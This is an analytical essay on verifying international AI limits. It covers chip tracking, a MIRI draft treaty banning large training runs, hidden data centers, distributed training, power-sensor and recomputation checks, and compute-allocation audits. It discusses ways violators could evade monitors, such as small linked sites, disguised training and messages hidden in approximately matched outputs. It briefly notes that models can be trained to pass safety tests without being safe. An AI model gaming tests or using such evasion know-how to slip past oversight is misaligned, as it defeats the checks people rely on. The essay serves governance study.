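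China also makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C can perform roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800, or four-fifths of an H100's. Production was the main constraint, at least at first. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. These chips are harder to verify than smuggled ones because they carry no American license conditions and Nvidia's servers cannot check their location. American supervisors were similarly unable to monitor India's Param.

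Better algorithms let developers train a given model with fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 limit. The same run on 750 H800s, just below the new limit on renting, would take about five months if the work divided equally well. A company could therefore train a leading model of 2024 without reaching the amount that BIS now calls significant.

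Supporters of chip export controls usually answer that better algorithms help everyone, so a country with ten times as many chips can still train a more capable model. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to keep the United States ahead. It does not justify controls meant to deny a rival a particular dangerous capability, because that capability requires fewer chips over time and China keeps the chips it already has.

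## Checking a ban on large AI training runs

To enforce rule A, the ban on training runs above a stated number of operations, inspectors would need to know about nearly every large group of AI chips in the world, but not who a customer is or what a model is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what this would involve, through a draft agreement with a commentary on each article. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

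### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft treats training runs differently according to their size:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, when retraining a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

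The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these models, so governments could not recall them but could forbid major changes to them.

The draft's main limit is about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek's V3, the 2024 model whose final training run took 57 days. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

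The draft would, however, let a technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. Someone would then have to check that a model approved for medicine really was a medical model, which is the kind of judgment a ban is supposed to avoid.

### How quickly chips could cross the limit

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would perform about 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about a million seconds, or 12 days. They would draw about 1.3 megawatts. By the performance ratings that US export officials use, about 440 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could do the same work in the same time.

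| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 | Power | When the site should be under watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 130 MW | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 13 MW | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.3 MW | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 130 kW | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 21 kW | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 1.3 kW | Never |

The last column comes from the timetable that accompanies the draft. For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines are close to the times in the second column, so governments would find each cluster about when it could finish a banned run started on the first day. The largest sites could break the rule within hours, but governments should already know where they are.

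These times are probably too short. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have trained V3 in about 17 days, less than a third of the time it actually took. A government planning inspections would still be wise to use the shorter times, since a violator might be more efficient than DeepSeek.

### Counting the chips

The count of AI chips would start at the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI review of the available methods, says that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors and cameras at those plants could record new chips before they ship.

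The millions of chips already in use are harder to count. Owners would have to declare them, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors. This is a better check than chemical weapons inspectors had on declared stockpiles, because the sales figures often come from outside the country under inspection. It works less well for Huawei's chips, since the seller and most buyers are in China, and it misses smuggled chips.

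The records would have to be very accurate. If the world had five million H100s, a 1 percent error would leave 50,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach the limit in less than six hours. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could report a thousand chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

### Finding the data centers

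Large data centers are easy to find. One with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes, so it needs heavy transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can pick up both. A government could bury the lines, but satellites would probably detect the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest also visiting aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center.

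They expect intelligence agencies to be able to find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic and think a government could probably hide a site with 5,000. Such a site would need about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Most of the electricity that data centers use goes to ordinary computing, and a satellite image is unlikely to show which kind of chip is inside. A navy could also power a hidden site with a ship's reactor.

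Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, with searches for secret buildings as a backup.

People may be the best source of evidence about small sites. A hidden data center needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, and any of them could talk. The draft promises whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad and makes punishing them a violation. Inspectors could also interview technicians and follow the black market in chips.

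The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and could carry out no more than 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The two countries would still have their own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would not prove a violation.

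### Gathering the chips into watched sites

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Smaller groups of chips above the limit might have to move to a shared building, where their owners could still use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

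The draft would require owners to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and to wait for approval. Governments would update their lists of chips at least every 90 days. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

The draft agreement gives governments 120 days to gather every group of chips above the limit, but the timetable published with it allows two years for groups of 16 to 100. Two years seems more realistic because such small groups are hard to find.

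Locating chips by the delay in their replies could eventually replace some of this gathering. Until the chips can withstand tampering by a government that has them in its own laboratory, inspectors would have to see them.

### Showing that no large run takes place

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to show that nobody is using them for a banned training run. The simplest step is to rule out sites with too few chips for such a run. At larger sites, inspectors could add up the chip-hours spent on work they have verified and check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a banned run.

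Inspectors can leave very little of a site's computing unaccounted for. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 26 times the limit in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of its computing. A violator willing to wait a year could reach the limit with 32 of those chips. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent.

Honest operators might struggle to meet that standard. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations without the repeats might take 1.5 × 10^25 with them, and the difference is five times the draft's limit. Inspection would be easier if inspectors could prove that a group of chips could not take part in a large run, for example because its connections to other chips were too slow.

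If inspectors cannot get enough assurance any other way, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved devices must then continuously confirm that the chips stay off. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the building's power supply, its backup generators and perhaps the heat it gives off. If the building also houses ordinary computers that have to keep running, the operator could unplug only the AI chips and stack them on a table in view of a camera, which would be fairly convincing evidence that they are off.

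A ban on large training runs is almost as easy to check as a ban on an object, but only if the chips are unplugged. An inspector then needs no access to code and learns no trade secrets. However, the owner can't use the chips for lawful work either, and could start a forbidden run soon after plugging them back in.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to design and put into use:

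| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images and heat sensing | High | Under 1 year |
| Informants, spies and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring what enters and leaves a data center | High | Under 2 years |
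| Locating chips by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year |

A "high" rating means that engineers basically know how to build the method, not that it would catch a determined government. Satellite imaging, for instance, gets the top rating even though, according to the review, satellites would probably miss a medium-sized secret site.

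The time estimates also assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates. Still, a government willing to let foreign inspectors into its data centers could probably begin verification within a year or so, while one that insisted on remote checks would probably have to wait for new hardware.

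### Is stopping AI easier than regulating it?

Some supporters of a halt would go further than MIRI's draft. They argue that stopping all AI development, by dismantling the AI chip supply chain, would be easier than allowing some kinds of AI and forbidding others.

One argument about hidden chips is that inspectors have more to track every year as long as factories keep making chips. If a shipment disappeared and the United States said it had lost the chips rather than hidden them, China would have to believe this or consider the agreement broken.

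Governments that keep their chips would also have to agree on which computations to authorize. A fixed list of existing models is the simplest choice, but a permitted model can help researchers develop better AI, and a user can split a forbidden task into requests that each look innocent. If governments also allowed new models that passed safety tests, they would have to agree on the tests. Each government would prefer tests that favored its own models, and developers can train a model to pass a particular test without making it safe.

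The strongest argument for eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them, rather than only restricting their use, is how quickly chips can be switched to a banned use. A country with a data center full of chips can withdraw from an agreement and start training the same day, and it might need only days to adapt an existing model to a forbidden purpose. If the chips and factories no longer existed, other governments would have years to respond.

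Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure if everyone had given it up. But their draft leaves the chips running so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspectors to make up for the shorter warning time. Their proposal therefore has only some of the advantages that supporters claim for a complete stop.

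The main reply is that ease of checking is only one consideration. Police could enforce a ban on cars more easily than a speed limit, but few people would want one. Someone can accept that a use restriction is harder to enforce and still prefer it, because a halt would also mean giving up new medicines and other benefits of better AI. Supporters of a halt would answer that these benefits don't matter if the restriction fails and the result is a catastrophe. The disagreement depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how often checks on its use would fail, neither of which can be judged from how easy a halt is to police.

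The argument also sets politics aside, but politics affects whether governments cheat as well as whether they sign. A government that expects to gain enough from AI to break a use restriction may refuse a halt for the same reason.

### Training spread over many small sites

A ban is easiest to check when a large run needs a large data center. Distributed training makes a large site less necessary, because several small data centers can do the same work. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different examples, and the sites regularly exchange their adjustments.

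Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000 each. If this raised the cost of the run by 30 percent, a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford the increase. Google had already trained some Gemini models across several data centers by 2024, although it had very fast connections between them.

With a limit as low as 10^24, the sites could be much smaller. Eleven groups of 16 H100s, 176 chips in all, would cost about $5.5 million. If spreading out the work required 30 percent more computing, they could reach the limit in about 86 days. Each group would use about as much electricity as 20 homes, and none would be large enough to need declaring on its own.

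This example probably makes cheating look easier than it is. Very small sites with ordinary internet connections might lose far more than 30 percent, and few developers achieve half of a chip's top speed. But even if the violator needed ten times as many chips, 110 small rooms would be much harder to find than one large data center.

The draft treats chips as a single group if they have fast connections or work together on the same task. That makes the eleven linked groups illegal, but an inspector has to know that they are linked. The draft also bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored sites. Governments would therefore have to check what researchers are working on as well as what the chips are doing.

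### Better algorithms and the people who write them

The limit on operations would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations could match what a run of 10^24 achieves today. Sixteen H100s can complete such a run in about a week, and the draft would not require anyone to report it.

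Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

If governments kept lowering the limit, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, so their draft instead restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make those chips. An international office would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

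Much of this research needs few chips, so inspectors would have to follow people. The draft proposes several methods:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related fields.
- Governments would keep track of where those people are employed.
- Auditors would work inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories.
- Inspectors at medium-sized training runs would look for unlisted methods, which could be a sign of secret research.

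Keeping track of AI researchers and giving them other work seems possible at first, because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, perhaps only hundreds of whom are essential. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they set up a center to help Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to work for another country's nuclear program.

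About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might not.

Inspectors would also have to judge the purpose of research. The draft allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but restricts research that makes AI more capable in general. A hospital team that finds a way to train its diagnostic model with a tenth of the data may have found a better way to train any model. An inspector reading its code would have to decide which kind of research it was, and the team itself may not have known when it began.

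Watching people is less useful because AI models can also do research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so Scher and colleagues' August 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence is out of date. A permitted model running in a monitored data center could help invent the next training method without breaking any limit on training.

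### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They add that China would gain from any rule that slowed the leader, since it is behind in chips and in the most capable models.

They also think inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a fraud without any change in the building. AI depends on chip-hours, weights, skilled people and electricity, and in their view, "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." As evidence, they point to leaks in the present controls, including a case in Singapore in which three men were charged over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They want the United States and its allies to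 deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access without negotiating.

The legal brief example is a good objection to rule C, but not to rule A. A limit on training applies to how the model was made, so an inspector does not need to know what anyone asks it. Inspectors can also check some of the inputs by counting chips and measuring electricity, at least at large sites, so it is too strong to say that they cannot check any. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracing chips, including those already abroad, and American officials would have to do this without any right to enter a Chinese data center.

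Smuggling is better evidence for their side, because nobody knows where all the chips are. An agreement would help somewhat, since it would oblige China to look for smuggled chips that it now has good reason to ignore. But the United States would still have to judge whether China had declared all of them. If China kept back 10,000 H100s, a training run on them could exceed the draft's limit in little more than a day.

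Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, but they also note that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. Better inspection would not have solved that problem. In its draft, MIRI tries to address it by authorizing sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centers. Those threats might deter a small country, but the United States or China seems much less likely to bomb the other's data centers over a training run.

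The point about unequal openness is the hardest to answer. American companies publish a lot, employ people who talk to journalists and can be sued. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret site would take a much greater risk, even with a promise of asylum. Whistleblowers matter most for finding small sites, so the same agreement could give China better evidence about the United States than the United States would get about China.

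## Checking that data centers do only permitted work

Under a ban on large training runs, an operator can satisfy inspectors by unplugging its chips. Rule B lets the chips stay on, as long as they run only approved models and do no training. Lawful and unlawful work then use the same chips, cables and electricity, so inspectors have to establish what the chips are computing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, calls this kind of checking inference-only verification. Occasional visits would prove little, so most proposals rely on devices that stay in the building.

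### Slowing the connections between chips

One approach is to make training impractical instead of watching for it. Groups of chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange their adjustments to its weights, and for a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes. Inference needs far less communication because each group can hold its own copy of the model and exchange only tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

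If inspectors divided a data center into groups of chips just large enough to run the approved model, and replaced the fast cables between groups with links of one gigabit a second, sending 2 terabytes over such a link would take about four and a half hours. That would be too slow for ordinary training, which exchanges data every few seconds or minutes. But a group generating 10,000 tokens a second would need to send only about 40 kilobytes a second, well under a thousandth of the link's capacity.

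This stops working if developers find training methods that communicate less, and it doesn't affect models small enough to train inside one group. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore suggests further measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. This would erase a new version of a model before it finished uploading to the servers that run it. The slow link in the example would carry less than 2 percent of the model in five minutes.

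The author thinks any one of the proposed measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that a workaround would take at least a year to develop unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception is large because AI plays a growing role in research. The author knows of no prototype that is strict enough.

### Measuring electricity and network traffic

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which a sensor can detect without access to any code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures the current in it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, then fitted a statistical model to only the idling and inference. The model flagged anything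 that did not resemble these two activities as suspicious, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise them. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

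These are very good results, but a data center has far more chips. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, or roughly one every three seconds. They could ignore single alarms and respond only when hundreds of monitors went off together, which should happen during a large training run. But a software update that reached every chip at once might also set off all the monitors.

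The method also depends on an honest recording of normal work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip idled, which made the fault obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It might then miss hidden training, with no false alarms to suggest a problem. Inspectors would need to control what the chips did during the recording, and probably make a new one whenever the permitted software changed. Even then, they could not identify the model from the current.

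Inspectors can copy a data center's network traffic and compare it with the work the operator declared. A network tap makes the copy, for instance by splitting off some of the light in an optical fiber. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, stock exchanges already use taps that can handle 800 gigabits a second or more, and affordable chips can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic at that speed. It is still unclear whether optical splitters would work on the links between AI chips, or what work an operator could still hide from the taps.

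### Asking the chip

Attestation would use a data center's chips to identify the software and model they run. When a chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of each program it loads and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key stored in its hardware. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software and model. If everything works, this is the most direct evidence available, because it identifies the model as well as the type of work.

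*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some security features of this kind are already common, since cloud customers want them too. But the main difficulty is trusting the chip. China would worry that a chip designed by an American company might contain a hidden way to send false reports, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. An owner with a well-equipped laboratory might also extract the key, as with location checks. Baker and colleagues want openly published designs that many experts have examined, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Chip companies would then have to adopt these designs, and owners might have to replace their older chips.

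An approved program can also do unapproved work if it is too flexible. Many AI programs can either train models or run them, depending on the instructions they receive, so the approved list would have to be limited to software that can only run them. Attestation relies on cryptographic signatures, and on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

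### One batch, from log to recomputed sample

Recomputation avoids trusting the operator's chips by repeating some of their work elsewhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would record enough to identify every pass through a model, along with the hardware that ran it and the time. Suppose a server in such a system answers 64 customers' requests in a single batch. The check would go roughly as follows:

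1. **Log.** The operator records the requests, the answers, the model's fingerprint, the server and the time. It also records the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes when it picks its words.
2. **Commitment.** A tap computes a fingerprint of the traffic and gives it to the inspectors. The operator keeps the log.
3. **Selection.** Later, the inspectors pick the batch at random. They already have its fingerprint, so the operator cannot rewrite the log without being found out.
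4. **Transfer.** The operator loads the batch and the approved model into a small, isolated group of computers that both sides guard. These computers confirm that the fingerprints match.
5. **Recomputation.** They run the model on the same requests with the same seed and compare the answers.
6. **Result.** The inspectors learn only whether the answers matched.

If the server had been running a different model, the answers would almost certainly differ. If it had been training, it would have had no genuine answers to log unless it had also done the inference.

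As with exported chips, a small sample can be enough to detect false records. If a fraction f of the logged batches is false and inspectors recompute n of them, the chance of finding at least one false batch is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose the site processes a million batches a day and inspectors recompute 100.

| Share of batches that are false | Caught within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
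| 1% | 63% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 7% | 26% |

On similar chips, the extra computing would be a ten-thousandth of what the site uses. In two days, this system would make as many checks as the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024.

In practice, answers don't always match even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add up millions of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and a tiny difference in a total can occasionally change a word the model writes and everything after it.

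Engineers can make inference repeatable by fixing the order of calculations, though this sometimes slows it down. Otherwise, inspectors have to accept answers that match only approximately, which lets the operator hide a little information in them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding target of leaving less than 0.01 percent of the channel's capacity for hidden messages.

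A cryptographic proof could replace the second computation, so inspectors would not have to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response. But even a perfect proof that a model produced a response does not show what else the same chips were doing that day.

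### Looking for work that nobody declared

Recomputation can find false entries in a log but not missing ones, so inspectors must also check that declared work and idle time account for all the chips' time. An eight-chip server has 192 chip-hours in a day. If its log lists 150 chip-hours of inference and its power meter indicates 30 of idling, 12 chip-hours are unaccounted for.

If the declared work doesn't account for all of the chips' time, the gap might be forbidden training or just a poor estimate. Inspectors have to know how quickly the declared work should run, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate how long it takes. If the software runs at half of the chips' top speed but the operator claims that 40 percent is the best it can do, work that takes 80 percent of the day will appear to fill all of it. Inspectors could time the software on their own computers, but the operator might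 have written it to be slow. Baker and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: predicting the best speed and power use for a given job, and recognizing code or data designed to fool a partial recomputation.

Wiping memory would also help. Between training steps, a model has to be stored somewhere, usually in the chips' memory. Inspectors could require the operator to fill that memory with random data and prove that the chips still hold all of it, which would leave no room for a hidden model. The operator would then have to reload the approved model from outside through a tapped cable.

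### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these techniques with evidence from people. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and considered only large projects, meaning those that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the job into four parts. Two concern declared work: confirming that models and their outputs came about as claimed, and testing whether the models, data and code meet the rules. The other two are accounting for all the computing at known data centers and making sure there are no hidden ones. They then propose six sources of evidence, or layers:

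| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips make of their own work | Inspectors have to trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, together with recomputation | Unsolved technical problems, and new sensors to make and install |
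| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people can lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for other countries to check |

Each layer, fully built, is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88 percent. The layers probably aren't fully independent, though. A workforce loyal enough to keep quiet would defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. The taps and sensors may send their data to the same trusted computers, and a flaw in those computers could defeat both.

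The checks must also not help anyone steal a model. Recomputation is the most sensitive step because the trusted computers need a working copy of the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest having both sides examine the devices and physically secure the computers that analyze the data. Inspectors would learn whether a rule had been broken without learning the contents of the model or its data. Leaving small users out of the system also limits what inspectors can collect. If devices could shut chips down as well as monitor them, several parties would have to approve each use so that no government could switch off a rival's data centers on its own.

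Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and could start much sooner. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) judges that many agreements could be verified even on pessimistic assumptions, though some would need large investments first.

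### What exists so far

The most complete prototype of recomputation comes from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines network taps with a technique called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. DiFR measures how far an answer diverges from the output of a trusted copy of the model, so small rounding differences need not count as violations. The pilot shows that engineers can assemble such a system, but Amodo's account gives no error rates, so it is not yet known how often the system would detect cheating or wrongly flag an honest operator. The full approach requires 17 engineering tasks, of which Amodo has rated only four as active.

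Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods, and publishes both failures and successes. This is close to the joint testing that Daley recommended doing before governments commit to positions, except that only one side's experts are taking part.

| Technique | State of development in late 2026 |
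|---|---|
| Current sensors | Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings, with the error rates above |
| Recomputation of inference | Amodo's pilot on one rack, no error rates given |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Anthropic's FlashProve |
| Network taps | Parts on sale, use between AI chips uncertain |
| Memory wipes | Early tests |
| Attestation | Available in some chips, but not in a form that rival governments could trust |
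| Connections slow enough to prevent training | On paper |
| Accounting for all the computing at a large site | On paper |

A complete system that could withstand a determined government also exists only on paper. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Verification tools would let governments turn them back on.

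AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for new devices, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with broad access to buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. An inspector who can read a team's messages for six months has a good chance of finding out what the team is doing, but would also learn information very valuable to a rival. The United States dropped "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections for a similar reason, so this plan may need even more political will than the devices would.

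### Where inference ends and training begins

All these methods rely on inference and training being separate activities. Reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its first training run, mixes them. The model uses inference to attempt a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely.

As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. If a model makes 16 equally long attempts at a problem and the developer trains only on the best one, inference takes 32 operations per weight for every 6 of training, or about 84 percent of the total computing. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of more inference for governance depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models in their own laboratories.

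A developer could produce those attempts at an inference-only site and send them elsewhere for training. The model would be on the approved list, and every recomputed sample would match. Inspectors at the site could not see what happened to the text afterward, so they could not tell whether the work served a forbidden purpose. This matters less if inspectors cover nearly every large site, because the developer would have nowhere to do the training, though it would still have the text if the agreement ended.

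An approved model could also help invent better training methods, as it could under a ban on large training runs, and the log would show only that it had answered requests. Inspectors could try to read the requests, but a question about speeding up matrix multiplication might come from a weather service or an AI laboratory. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could also use the models it serves to customers, or another company's models, to do its research. Rule B therefore limits changes to models better than it limits AI research, even without adding rules about what users may ask a model to do, which raise separate problems.

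### Which to verify first

The best-known plan for introducing these checks is *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. In this plan, part of a scenario called AI 2040, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Lui explains that the plan would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later.

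Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Auditors would work in data centers and chip factories, and the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. If China had the equivalent of two million H100s, the remaining 1.5 percent would be the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, which could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in less than ten hours.

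Starting with inference makes good technical sense. With a short list of approved models and programs, inspectors know exactly what should be running, and they can check one batch without knowing anything about the previous one. In training, every step depends on the one before it, and the developer keeps changing the code and data. An inspector who recomputes part of a training run also has to judge whether the run's methods are allowed.

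Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she sees some use in it and does not propose starting with training instead. She notes that verifying training is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue. If inference-only checks are the only ones ready when negotiations start, governments that want to permit some training will have no good way to check it. They might then reject the whole agreement, or allow training and rely on trust.

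An inference-only rule may also be hard to maintain for long. Developers train models to correct faults, including security flaws, and a hospital may want to adapt a model to its own records. Each exception would require inspectors who can verify training. But if engineers divided their effort equally between verifying inference and verifying training, and neither system was ready in time, governments would have to fall back on unplugging the chips. Putting inference first makes sense as long as work on verifying training starts before the inference system is finished.

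### Auditing shares of compute

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a less demanding system for companies, called verified compute allocation disclosures, which would not need a treaty. A company would regularly report what share of its compute goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the report. Lifland says the auditor would need to confirm both that the compute it can see is used as claimed and that there is no other compute. He argues that almost any plan to slow AI down, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips.

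Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the system would work:

1. The company logs every job, with the chips and hours it used and who ran it. For inference, it also records the model and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and people.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the errors.
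4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The most important category is capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a company that moves most of its compute out of this category:

| Purpose | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work later used for training | 66% | 20% |
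| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers a simpler rule for a temporary pause, requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. This would be easier to check because an auditor would not have to decide which research counts as safety.

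Lifland would rather limit research than only delay training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods during a delay, companies can use all of them at once when it ends, and progress may come in a sudden burst. But a limit on research requires the auditor to judge what the research is for. A team that studies how a model reasons may be looking for signs of deception, and may also discover how to make it reason better. Dean and Larsen count work that does both as capabilities research, so a team can't justify it by pointing to its safety benefits. Many borderline cases remain.

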